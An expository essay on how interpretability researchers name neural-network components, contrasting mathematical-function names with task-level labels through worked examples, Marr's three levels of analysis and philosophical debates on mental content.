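# Naming the parts of a neural network: by mathematical function or by task

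## What the parts of a network are and how they get their names

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Developers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they rarely understand the steps the network learns for turning an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. They divide a trained network into components, study what each one does, and give it a name, such as "vertical edge" neuron, "name mover" head, or "Texas" feature. Some names describe an operation on numbers, while others use a word from the task under study or the subject of the data. Most components could have either kind of name, and the choice affects how readers expect the component to behave on untested inputs.

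### The parts

The smallest part that usually gets a name is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel and pass their results on together.

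Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and a layer of ordinary neurons. Every layer takes the vector at each position as input and adds its result to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. After the last block, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If there were only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

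Much of this vocabulary goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The usual way to write an attention layer stacks the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. As *Transformer Circuits*, a blog review of the paper, explains, Elhage and colleagues wrote the same calculation as a sum in which each head adds its own term to the residual stream:

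$$W_O\,[h_1;\dots;h_m] = W_O^{1}h_1 + \dots + W_O^{m}h_m$$

The two sides are equal for every input. Only the right-hand side gives each head a separate output that a researcher could name.

Single neurons make awkward units for naming. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads have the same trouble. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons in a layer, by giving each property a direction (a fixed combination of many neurons' activations) and having only a few properties active at once. The sparse autoencoder is a tool built on that idea. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector **a** as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

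$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_n\mathbf{d}_n$$

Here each **d** is a learned direction, each f measures how active that direction is on the current token, and **b** is a constant. Training pushes most of the f's to zero. A feature is one dictionary item together with its activation on each token.

The approximation can be poor. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even correctly naming every item in the dictionary would have left much of the model undescribed.

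The word "feature" can be confusing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property its content. Here, "feature" always means the internal item, so "the coffee feature" is a direction in a network that somebody has labelled "coffee", whether or not the label is accurate.

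Components that together produce some behaviour form a circuit. Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. In an ablation, they remove the component's contribution, or replace it with its average, and observe what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a model completing "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment reveals nothing about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

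### Two kinds of name

A mathematical-function name describes the operation a component performs on its inputs, regardless of what those inputs are about. A task-level label takes its words from the task or subject matter, such as "coffee feature" or "deception direction". Many names combine the two. For example, researchers used "name mover" for attention heads that copied people's names in one sentence-completion task, which combines an operation (moving) with a subject (names). David Marr's levels of description, which separate what a system computes from how it computes it, offer a finer vocabulary for the same contrast.

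A network small enough to check by hand shows how naming a part by its mathematical function differs from naming it by its task. The network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. One neuron computes ReLU(x − y), the other computes ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum.

| x | y | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At most one of the neurons is active at a time, and the sum is always |x − y|, the distance between the inputs. If x and y are the brightnesses of two neighbouring pixels, the output is zero inside a patch of even colour and large where a light region meets a dark one, and anyone studying the network would call it an edge detector. If x is instead the amount on an invoice and y the payment received, they would call the same network, with identical weights, a mismatch detector.

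Both labels are right on the inputs that prompted them, but both can mislead a reader about other inputs. If an invoice is for 100 dollars and the payment is 100 euros, a reader who knows the network as a mismatch detector will expect a nonzero output, but the output is |100 − 100| = 0, as the formula predicts. If a customer has agreed to settle a bill of 500 in two instalments of 250, the formula correctly predicts an output of 250 after the first instalment, even though nothing is wrong.

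A name that gives only the mathematical function can make a part hard to find. Somebody searching a large accounting system for the part that catches unpaid bills gets little help from the name "absolute difference", because the system may compute hundreds of absolute differences. This part differs from the others in where its inputs come from and what happens to its output, and the formula contains neither.

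### Input side, output side and in between

A name can also describe either what makes a component active or what happens once it is active. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of description and would prefer to have both. In the invoice network, the neuron ReLU(x − y) is active when the customer has paid too little, and ReLU(y − x) when the customer has paid too much. Names based on what activates these neurons would be opposites. Both neurons raise the mismatch score, so they would share a name based on their effect on the output.

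To describe which inputs a component responds to, researchers mostly collect the examples that activate it most strongly and look for what they share, increasingly with the help of another language model. To describe the output of a component in a language model, they can multiply its contribution to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the logits and see which tokens it promotes. This calculation, a generalisation of the "logit lens", captures only the component's direct effect, so an attention head that matters because a later layer uses its output may seem to promote no particular tokens.

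Other components sit in the middle of a computation, and their names describe neither the input text nor the output word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. A blog review of the paper describes a case in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Dallas" features became active, then "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap had the effect one would expect from the name "Texas", so the name rests on more than a resemblance among examples. It is still a task-level label, because it identifies the state the feature stands for but not the operation by which later layers get from a state to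 its capital.

People who use such names tend to conflate what activates a part with how the part affects the output. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a practitioner who asks about an image network, "which filters encode 'dog', and what happens if I amplify them?" (A filter is a unit that the network applies at every place in the image.) The first half of the question is about inputs and the second half is about outputs, and amplifying a filter that responds to dogs does not necessarily make the network report more dogs.

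A part's name can also depend on where the research starts. Some researchers start from a component and look for its role, while others start from a concept, such as deception, and look for a component that matches it, so the label comes first. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its procedure retrieves features by label, then gives the labels and the passages that activate each feature to a language model, which proposes a new name. The new names often replaced broad genre labels with specific narrative operations, and the procedure discarded candidates that mostly responded to formatting. These names come closer to describing what a feature does, but they still describe it in terms of stories rather than as a function that could be written as a formula.

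### Wishful mnemonics

Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. A component's name is a very short prediction of this kind, and a reader who has only the name will apply it well beyond the original experiment. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A unit that responds to fingers in such a model could easily be named the "fish" unit, since it helps the model recognise fish in the training photographs. Someone relying on that name would wrongly expect the unit to respond to a fish in open water and not to a hand holding a cup.

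Long before anyone was labelling neurons, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about names of this kind in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), calling them wishful mnemonics. He was criticizing programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" or a data structure "GOAL". A programmer who does this is begging the question, he wrote, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott suggested that the programmer call the loop "G0034" and then see whether he could persuade anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

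McDermott's programmers chose a name first and hoped that the code would come to match it, whereas most interpretability researchers who name a head or a feature have looked at some evidence. For them the wishful step comes later, when they start to apply a name based on one set of inputs to all inputs. McDermott's remedy is also impractical. The 16 million items of a large dictionary start out with only serial numbers, as he recommended, and nobody can do much with them until somebody describes them in words.

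Mitchell argues that such terms mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their systems, even though experts know the terms are shorthand. One of her examples is a set of language tasks that researchers named "General Language Understanding Evaluation". After machines passed the human score, headlines announced that a model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. But the tasks covered only a narrow part of general language understanding, and machines could pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A component named after a task has the same weakness, because its name can be no more accurate than the description of the task.

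### "Attention" as kernel smoothing

McDermott's complaint also applies to the name "attention", which refers to a central operation in a transformer. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) argues that this operation is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published independently in 1964.

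The method estimates the value of a function at a new point x₀ from known pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). One could simply find the xᵢ most similar to x₀ and report its yᵢ. Kernel smoothing takes an average of all the y's instead, and gives more weight to those whose x is more similar to x₀:

$$\hat{y}(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{K(x_i, x_0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j, x_0)}$$

The kernel K measures similarity. Attention results from the choice

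$$K(x_i, x_0) = e^{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{(\mathbf{M}x_i)\cdot(\mathbf{N}x_0)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here **M** and **N** are matrices that the network learns, and d is the length of the vectors. The transformer literature calls x₀ the "query", the xᵢ the "keys" and the yᵢ the "values". In self-attention, the form that language models use, each value is a linear function of the corresponding xᵢ. Each head is one smoother with its own matrices.

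For example, if three positions have exponents 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as for the three logits earlier because the formula is the same. If their values are 10, 20 and 30, the head's output is about 14.2.

Shalizi thinks the psychological term "attention" is "at best a joke". He writes that human attention selects, while the formula gives some weight to every available vector, and that what a person attends to depends on the person's current state, while the formula depends only on similarity between vectors. He is right about the formula, but both contrasts are weaker in a working model. If the largest exponent in the example is raised from 2 to 12, that position receives more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, which for practical purposes is selection. In the later layers, x₀ already contains the results of the earlier ones, so the similarity does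 depend on something like the current state of the computation. But the word "attention" also suggests, without support, a subject that notices things and finds them important. A large weight means that a vector contributed heavily to an average, which it may do without affecting the answer.

The psychological terms "query" and "key" also hide a symmetry that the formula makes plain. Multiplying both **M** and **N** by the same rotation matrix leaves every value of K unchanged. The individual entries of a transformed query or key are therefore partly a matter of convention, and a researcher who assigns a meaning to one of them might be naming an accident of training.

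Shalizi warns that his notebooks record someone working things out and are likely to contain errors. The identification of attention with kernel smoothing doesn't depend on his authority, since he credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing it in 2019 and anyone can check the algebra. He also acknowledges that it explains little, because statisticians and computer scientists worked on kernel methods for years without building anything like a modern language model. The word "smoothing" can also be misleading, because it suggests blurring many values together, whereas a head with nearly all its weight on one position simply copies. And the description is true of every standard transformer attention head, so it gives no way to distinguish a head that copies names from one that does something else.

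## Marr's three levels applied to a network and to its parts

Kernel smoothing describes the arithmetic that every attention head performs, but it does not explain why that arithmetic helps a model finish a sentence. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a similar gap in brain research. He thought that the wiring of nerve cells in the visual system could explain how the cells behave, but not why they respond to the patterns they do. He compared researchers who hope to explain perception from neurons alone to somebody who examines feathers to find out how birds fly.

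Marr asked three questions about any machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry out those steps. Later writers usually call these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. "Computational" can mislead, because here it refers to the problem the machine solves, while the method of solving it belongs to the algorithmic level.

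### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. What it computes is addition, which takes 3 and 4 to 7. The reason it adds, and does not multiply, lies in what people expect of a bill. Marr lists four expectations:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
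- Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing.

Each expectation matches a property of addition, and Marr calls it a mathematical theorem that together they define addition, which is a little too strong. A register that counts whole dollars and rolls over from 99 to 0 meets all four conditions, yet it would charge 20 dollars for two items at 60 dollars each. Ruling out this register requires another condition, for example that replacing an item with a more expensive one must raise the bill. Adding that condition still follows Marr's method, because it is also a fact about shopping that narrows down which function the register should compute.

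At the algorithmic level, the designer of the register chooses a way of writing numbers and a procedure that works on numbers written that way. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. With decimal numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry 1 to the next column when the sum exceeds 9. That procedure does not work on Roman numerals. Marr also points out that every notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. Decimal makes it easy to tell whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to tell whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse.

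The implementational level concerns the gears of an old cash register or the transistors of a new one. A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, using a brain and a pencil instead of transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, because each allows many choices at the level below.

### What a part computes, and why that is useful

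Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators discuss what a system computes and forget that Marr also asked why. They illustrate the difference with a group of cells in the brainstem that helps to control the eyes. The cells turn signals for the speed and direction of an eye movement into signals for the eye's position. What they compute is an integral, which means that they add up the velocity over time. Why they compute it is that the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity, so cells that computed a different function would not point the eyes in the right direction.

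A system can keep computing the same function (the "what") when the reason that function suits its task (the "why") no longer holds. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, discuss how the visual system judges depth by matching points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that it looks for a pairing in which no point has more than one partner and the shift between the two images changes smoothly almost everywhere. This finds the right partners because most surfaces in our world are smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel argue that computing the same function in a world of spiky objects would not match up the points. The label "depth matcher" would then be false, although a mathematical description of the system would still be true.

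These two halves of Marr's top level correspond to the two kinds of name. A mathematical-function name describes what a component computes. A task-level label suggests why the computation is useful, usually without giving the argument. Marr wanted the argument as well. Shagrir and Bechtel quote him as saying, about the outputs of a filter in early vision, that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we say why.

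The two-neuron network that compares an invoice x with a payment y computes the function |x − y|, and the label "mismatch detector" hints at its use. The full argument for the label is that a payment settles a bill when the two amounts are equal, and |x − y| is zero exactly when they are equal and grows with an error in either direction. This assumes that both amounts are in the same currency and that the customer pays all at once. The payment in euros and the bill in two instalments broke those assumptions, so the argument no longer justified the label.

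The two names are compatible as long as each answers its own question, but they conflict when someone reads the task label as a statement of what the component computes. Interpretations of Marr can encourage this. Shagrir and Bechtel report that most interpreters take his computational level to describe the task in terms of its subject matter, such as getting from light intensities to the edges of objects, while on another reading it describes only the mathematical function. The top-level description of the network would be "mismatch detector" on the usual reading and "absolute difference" on the mathematical one. Shagrir and Bechtel's own reading requires both the function and the facts about the world that make it suitable. I would extend their requirement from theories to names, so that a label is justified when it points to those facts.

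### Where the levels go in machine learning

Researchers who apply the three levels to machine learning disagree about where to put the network. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to the process of learning. One example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose the actions that earn the most reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which improves estimates of future reward from experience. The implementational level includes the neural network that stores those estimates and the method for adjusting its weights.

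This division helps clarify complaints about the program. A critic who objects that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is may mean that its goal should have included discovering objects, or that this type of network is a poor way to represent them. Hamrick and Mohamed expect readers to dispute their classifications, and they welcome this because it brings out hidden assumptions.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that such an analysis is useful for questioning design decisions but does not address what a trained network represents or which algorithm it has learned. They call applying the levels to the trained network trivial until somebody interprets the network, because one can call any network's activation vectors its representations and its forward pass (the whole calculation from input to output) its algorithm. They divide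 interpretation into finding which properties the vectors represent and finding which operations the network performs on them. Both belong to the algorithmic level, so their scheme would put a "Texas" feature and a head that copies earlier tokens at the same level.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also treats the bare forward pass as a poor explanation, but places it at a different level, the implementational one. A step-by-step record of the calculation proves that the network gives a certain output for a certain input. Such a record is always available, but it is rarely concise or illuminating.

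He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also apply the levels to trained networks, placing neurons and attention heads at the implementational level. Their example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. At the computational level, the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it might find the subject, determine whether it is singular or plural, and then choose the matching verb. At the implementational level, a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

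He and his colleagues think that interpretability researchers have mostly asked implementational questions and neglected the computational level. For deception, the neglected questions include how to define lying for an AI system and when a model could lie at all. Anyone who calls a component a "deception direction" assumes some answer to those questions.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also puts artificial neurons and circuits at the lowest level, but its computational level starts from the training objective, which for most language models is to predict the next token. This objective can explain behaviour without any knowledge of components. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is should not matter. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in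 which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. But every component of a language model is trained on the same objective, so the objective is no better than kernel smoothing at distinguishing one attention head from another.

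Even researchers who agree on the object of study can assign the levels differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies small networks that learn addition with wrap-around, like the register that rolled over at 100. Earlier analyses had disagreed about whether such networks all learn the same solution, and the paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed up levels of abstraction. It calls the networks' shared strategy both an "abstract algorithm" and a computational-level solution. By the standard of Marr's cash register, the computational level would contain addition with wrap-around and the reasons for wanting it, and the strategy would be algorithmic.

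### From the whole to a part

Much of this disagreement comes from applying the levels to different things. Hamrick and Mohamed show how the answers change when they turn from the whole of DQN to the part that processes images. That part's goal is to turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when objects move across the screen. Its algorithm is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every place in the image. Its implementation is now the ordinary processors and graphics processors that run the network. The network, which was at the implementational level of the game-playing program, is therefore at the algorithmic level of the vision system.

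McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, explains why this happens. A complex system has parts within parts, and the number of layers differs from system to system. A computer might do somebody's accounts by running a Lisp program, which it carries out as machine instructions, which in turn consist of operations in logic gates. Marr's levels are three kinds of question that one can ask at any layer, not three of the layers themselves. The questions are about the procedure itself, what its parts contribute to the larger system, and how simpler parts carry out each step.

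A step in the algorithm of a whole system is therefore a computational-level problem for the part that performs it. In a mechanical cash register with a ten-position wheel for each digit, carrying is one step in the algorithm for addition, but it is the whole job of the mechanism that connects two wheels. This mechanism advances the left-hand wheel by one position whenever the right-hand wheel passes from 9 to 0, because ten units make one ten. One can then ask how the mechanism does this and what it is made of.

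The same shift appears in the invoice network when one looks first at the whole circuit and then at one of its neurons.

| Level | Whole circuit | The neuron ReLU(x − y) |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What: the distance between x and y. Why: a payment settles a bill when the amounts are equal, and errors in both directions matter. | What: the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it does not. Why: the circuit must count a shortfall without letting the opposite difference cancel it. |
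| Algorithmic | Find the excess of x over y and the excess of y over x, then add them. | Subtract y from x, then replace a negative result with zero. |
| Implementational | Two ReLU neurons, with input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and output weights of 1. | Binary numbers and arithmetic instructions on a processor. |

Finding the excess of x over y is a step in the circuit's algorithm and also the problem that the neuron solves. The neuron behaves as it does because of the rest of the circuit. If the circuit added x − y and y − x, it would always get zero, so each neuron has to remove negative values before the sum. Invoices and payments explain why the circuit computes a distance, and they help explain the neuron's behaviour only through its role in the circuit.

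The "why" of a part can change even if the part itself does not. McClamrock's example is an air valve in a carburettor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. The neuron ReLU(x − y) can change roles in the same way, because a different network could compute the same distance as

$$|x-y| = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + (y-x)$$

where y − x goes straight to the output without passing through a neuron. With inputs of 7 and 3, this gives 8 − 4 = 4, and with 3 and 7 it gives 0 + 4 = 4. The neuron has the same formula as before and is active on the same inputs. But its job is now to correct the sign of a total that would otherwise be negative. If somebody removes the neuron and enters 7 and 3, the original network outputs 0 and this one outputs −4.

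A task-level label such as "underpayment neuron" fits both networks and so hides this difference. It describes the neuron by the outermost layer, paying bills, and leaves out the circuit in between. Only one circuit separates the neuron from the bills here, but a large language model may have many layers of organisation between an attention head and the task a researcher chose to study. An explanation of why the head's operation is useful should start with the components that use its output. A formula alone is not enough either, since the neuron's formula is the same in both networks.

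McClamrock's view also gives people less reason to dispute which level a description belongs to. In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that traditional theories of the mind describe its algorithms and that neural-network models merely show how to implement them. James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who built such models, answered that their own models described the algorithms. McClamrock sees no point in arguing over this, because a system can have several algorithmic layers, one inside another. The same goes for the forward pass of a language model. An engineer programming a graphics processor can treat it as the algorithm that the processor has to run, while somebody who wants to know how the model gets from Dallas to Austin still has to find an algorithm within it.

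### Whether the lower two levels come apart

One objection to any scheme of this kind is that neural networks seem to blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. An engineer can write down the rules for carrying digits before deciding whether to build the register from gears or transistors. In a trained network, the same weights both determine the steps and carry them out, so it can seem pointless to ask about the algorithm and the implementation separately.

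In the invoice network, the questions still have different answers. Suppose somebody multiplies the input weights of ReLU(x − y) by 10 and divides its output weight by 10. With inputs of 7 and 3, the neuron's activation rises from 4 to 40, but its contribution to the output is still 4. The weights have changed, but the circuit still computes two excesses and adds them. The network that corrects the sign of its total computes the same outputs by different steps. A description of the algorithm therefore has to group the original and rescaled networks together and separate them from the sign-correcting one, which a list of weights does not do.

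Bechtel and Shagrir make a similar reply about the brain, arguing that scientists look for patterns of organisation that produce the same result in many different materials. For example, if two units inhibit each other, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen much lower. Biologists have found this arrangement in the networks that regulate genes, and the analysis of the switch does not depend on what the units are made of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) makes the same separation in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must include both an algorithm and a mapping from each of the algorithm's variables to its location in the network.

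Part of the blurring may also come from treating neurons and weights as hardware. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) inserts a fourth level, computational architecture, between the algorithm and the physical technology. In a conventional computer, this level covers the processors, the memory and their organisation. The paper classes artificial neural networks as architectures too, which seems right for a language model, since its weights can be moved from one make of chip to another. On this view, the levels appear to blur because a network's algorithm depends closely on its architecture, while the chips belong to the physical level below.

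Even if these replies are right, a particular large model may not have an algorithm that people can state. Its steps might have no description much shorter than the full list of weights, and the algorithmic level would then contain little beyond the forward pass that Davies and Khakzar call trivial. When researchers propose a shorter description, they have to intervene on the network's internal activations to find out whether the network follows those steps or only gives the same answers.

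## The philosophical case for mathematical descriptions, and the objections

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a scientific theory of vision needs to mention what brain states are about. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan argues that the core of such a theory identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes and need not mention what its states are about. Her main example is a filter from Marr's theory of early vision. On her view, words such as "edge" belong to a commentary that connects the mathematics to the ability the theory is meant to explain. If she is right, naming a part by its mathematical function is more basic than naming it by its task, and a task-level label applies only in certain environments.

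### The filter and the word "edge"

In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), Marr and Hildreth wanted to find the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. Suppose six neighbouring points in a row have brightnesses 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. The steps from each point to the next are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, so the brightness rises most steeply between the third point and the fourth. The changes from one step to the next are 2, 4, −4 and −2, which switch from positive to negative at that same place. This change of sign is called a zero-crossing. Steady brightening, such as 10, 12, 14, 16, produces no zero-crossing because every step is the same size.

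Real images contain changes at many scales, so Marr and Hildreth first blur the image with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights. They then apply the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. The two operations combine into one filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

$$\nabla^2 G(r) = -\frac{1}{\pi\sigma^4}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

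Here r is the distance from the centre of the filter and σ sets the width of the blur. The output at a point is the sum of the surrounding brightnesses, each weighted by the formula's value at its distance. The weights are negative near the centre and positive beyond a distance of √2σ. They add up to zero, so a patch of even brightness gives an output of zero.

Marr and Hildreth proposed using the name "edge" only where filters of at least two different widths produce zero-crossings with the same position and orientation. A wide filter can blur two nearby changes into one and put the zero-crossing in the wrong place. Their justification was that in the physical world, creases, scratches, shadows and the boundaries of objects each occupy a definite place, so each one tends to affect several filters at the same spot.

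They were equally strict about cells in the visual cortex that other researchers had called bar detectors. Light in a central strip excites such a cell, and light on either side inhibits it. If the weights are −1, 2 and −1, a dim bar with brightnesses 10, 12 and 10 produces an output of 4, while a bright edge with brightnesses 10, 30 and 30 produces 20. The label "bar detector" describes the shape of the weights but is a poor predictor of what the cell responds to.

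### Mathematical content and cognitive content

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content that the states of such a filter could have. Their mathematical content is the numbers that go into and come out of the function, in this case an array of values and their rates of change. Their cognitive content comes from the ability the theory is meant to explain. For vision, it is light intensities and, at later stages, edges and surfaces.

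The mathematical description stays true when the filter's surroundings change. Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or inside an auditory system. If the six numbers above were the loudness of a sound at six neighbouring pitches, the zero-crossing would mark the border of a band of loud pitches. The task label would have to change, as it did when the two-neuron network compared invoices and payments instead of pixels.

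Egan (1992) makes the point in an earlier paper, *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, with an example from the philosopher Martin Davies. A component called the visex works out the structure of surfaces from the differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system, the audex, works out properties of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would behave differently. Egan concludes that they are the same computational mechanism, although a label based on seeing or hearing would have to change with every swap.

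A mathematical description also lets people use what they already know about the function. Egan's second example is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. With the target at (5, 7) and the hand at (2, 3), the hand has to move by (3, 4). A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can find his course by the same subtraction. Readers can easily see this likeness from the name "vector subtraction", but not from "reaching module".

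Like Shagrir and Bechtel, Egan includes in the theory the facts about the environment that make the function useful (here, that changes which show up at several scales usually come from something physical). She puts only the talk of representing edges into what she calls the "intentional gloss", using "intentional" in the philosophical sense of being about something.

People also need the gloss to speak of mistakes. When someone in dim light mistakes a shadow for the boundary of an object, the filter is computing its usual function correctly, and the error exists only in relation to the task of seeing what is there.

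### Visua and the edgedow

Egan tests the gloss with a thought experiment. A mechanism called Visua computes depth from the differences between two retinal images. Its states vary with the edges of objects, and a theorist's textbook describes it as representing edges. Another planet, Twin Earth, has an exact physical duplicate called Twin Visua. Light behaves differently there, so the duplicate's states vary with shadows instead of edges. Tracking shadows helps the local creatures find their way around, so Twin Visua is also part of a visual system.

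The publisher then asks for one edition that will sell on both planets. "Edge" is wrong on Twin Earth and "shadow" is wrong on Earth, so the theorist invents a property that covers both, the "edgedow", and says the mechanism represents edgedows. This label is true on both planets, but a duplicate of the mechanism on a third planet could track something else. The book also needs an appendix for each planet explaining how edgedows relate to the things readers want to know about, and sales on Earth fall. The publisher finally settles for a mathematical account that fits every world, with a separate interpretation for each.

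The story shows that a task-level label can be true of one mechanism and false of its exact duplicate, so inspecting the mechanism alone could not establish the label. A more general label only postpones the problem and is less useful to the people who wanted it. Marr and Hildreth's "edge" was already fairly broad, since it covered changes in lighting, including shadows, as well as changes in depth and surface.

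The story does not show that the label "edge" is only a convenience. As McClamrock observed, whether a valve in a carburettor is a choke or a throttle also depends on its surroundings, but there is still a fact about which one it is. Egan needs a further argument that the surroundings don't determine the content either.

### The frog

Egan discusses the case of a frog that shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view. Such things are usually flies, so the state they cause in the frog's visual system could be said to represent flies, but it could also be said to represent food, small dark moving things, or flies and BB pellets (the small shot from an air gun). Philosophers have added stranger candidates, such as undetached parts of flies. All of these are causally connected to the frog's state, and Egan thinks that no purely natural relation favours one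 of them and that looking for a single correct answer is futile. A writer chooses among the candidates according to what needs explaining.

Her conclusion is more convincing for some candidates than for others. Wherever there is a fly there are undetached parts of a fly, so "fly" and "undetached fly parts" lead to the same predictions, and the choice between them makes no practical difference. But "fly" and "small dark moving thing" lead to different predictions when a pellet rolls past the frog. The frog snaps at the pellet, which a reader who knew only the label "fly detector" would not have expected.

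"Small dark moving thing" therefore better describes what activates the state, while "food" better explains why frogs have such a state.

### Whether content belongs to the theory

Tyler Burge, by contrast, holds that Marr's theory identifies perceptual states partly by what they stand for in the normal environment, as Egan reports his view. A state that represents edges would then differ in kind from its shadow-following duplicate. Two features of the theory support this reading. Marr often describes the inputs and outputs of visual processes by their usual causes, and the processes depend on assumptions about the world, such as Shimon Ullman's assumption that moving points usually belong to rigid bodies. Three distinct views of four points on a rigid body, not all in one plane, are enough to recover its three-dimensional structure.

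Egan replies that such an assumption is built into a mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds when the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world of soft, wobbling objects, although animals that had it might not survive long there. She adds that Marr gives the retina's function as a formula and warns readers not to take the "edges" and "bars" of his first stage for things in the world. This is good evidence about the early stages but weaker evidence about the later ones, which Egan agrees can consistently be interpreted in terms of distant objects. Marr also remarks that a reasonable description of the retina depends on one's point of view, which fully supports neither side.

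In *Representationalism Defended*, Mohan Matthen accepts Egan's distinction between the two kinds of content but calls her boundary around the "theory proper" artificial. In his example, someone looks at a sphere, and the visual system computes a pattern, C, from the light. A cleverly lit surface that is not a sphere could produce the same pattern. The mathematical description is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to classify the second as an error. But people who see C cup their hands to pick the object up and expect it to roll down a slope. Matthen argues that if children everywhere develop these responses without much experience of spheres, then taking C for a sphere is an innate part of the visual system and not a comment added by a theorist.

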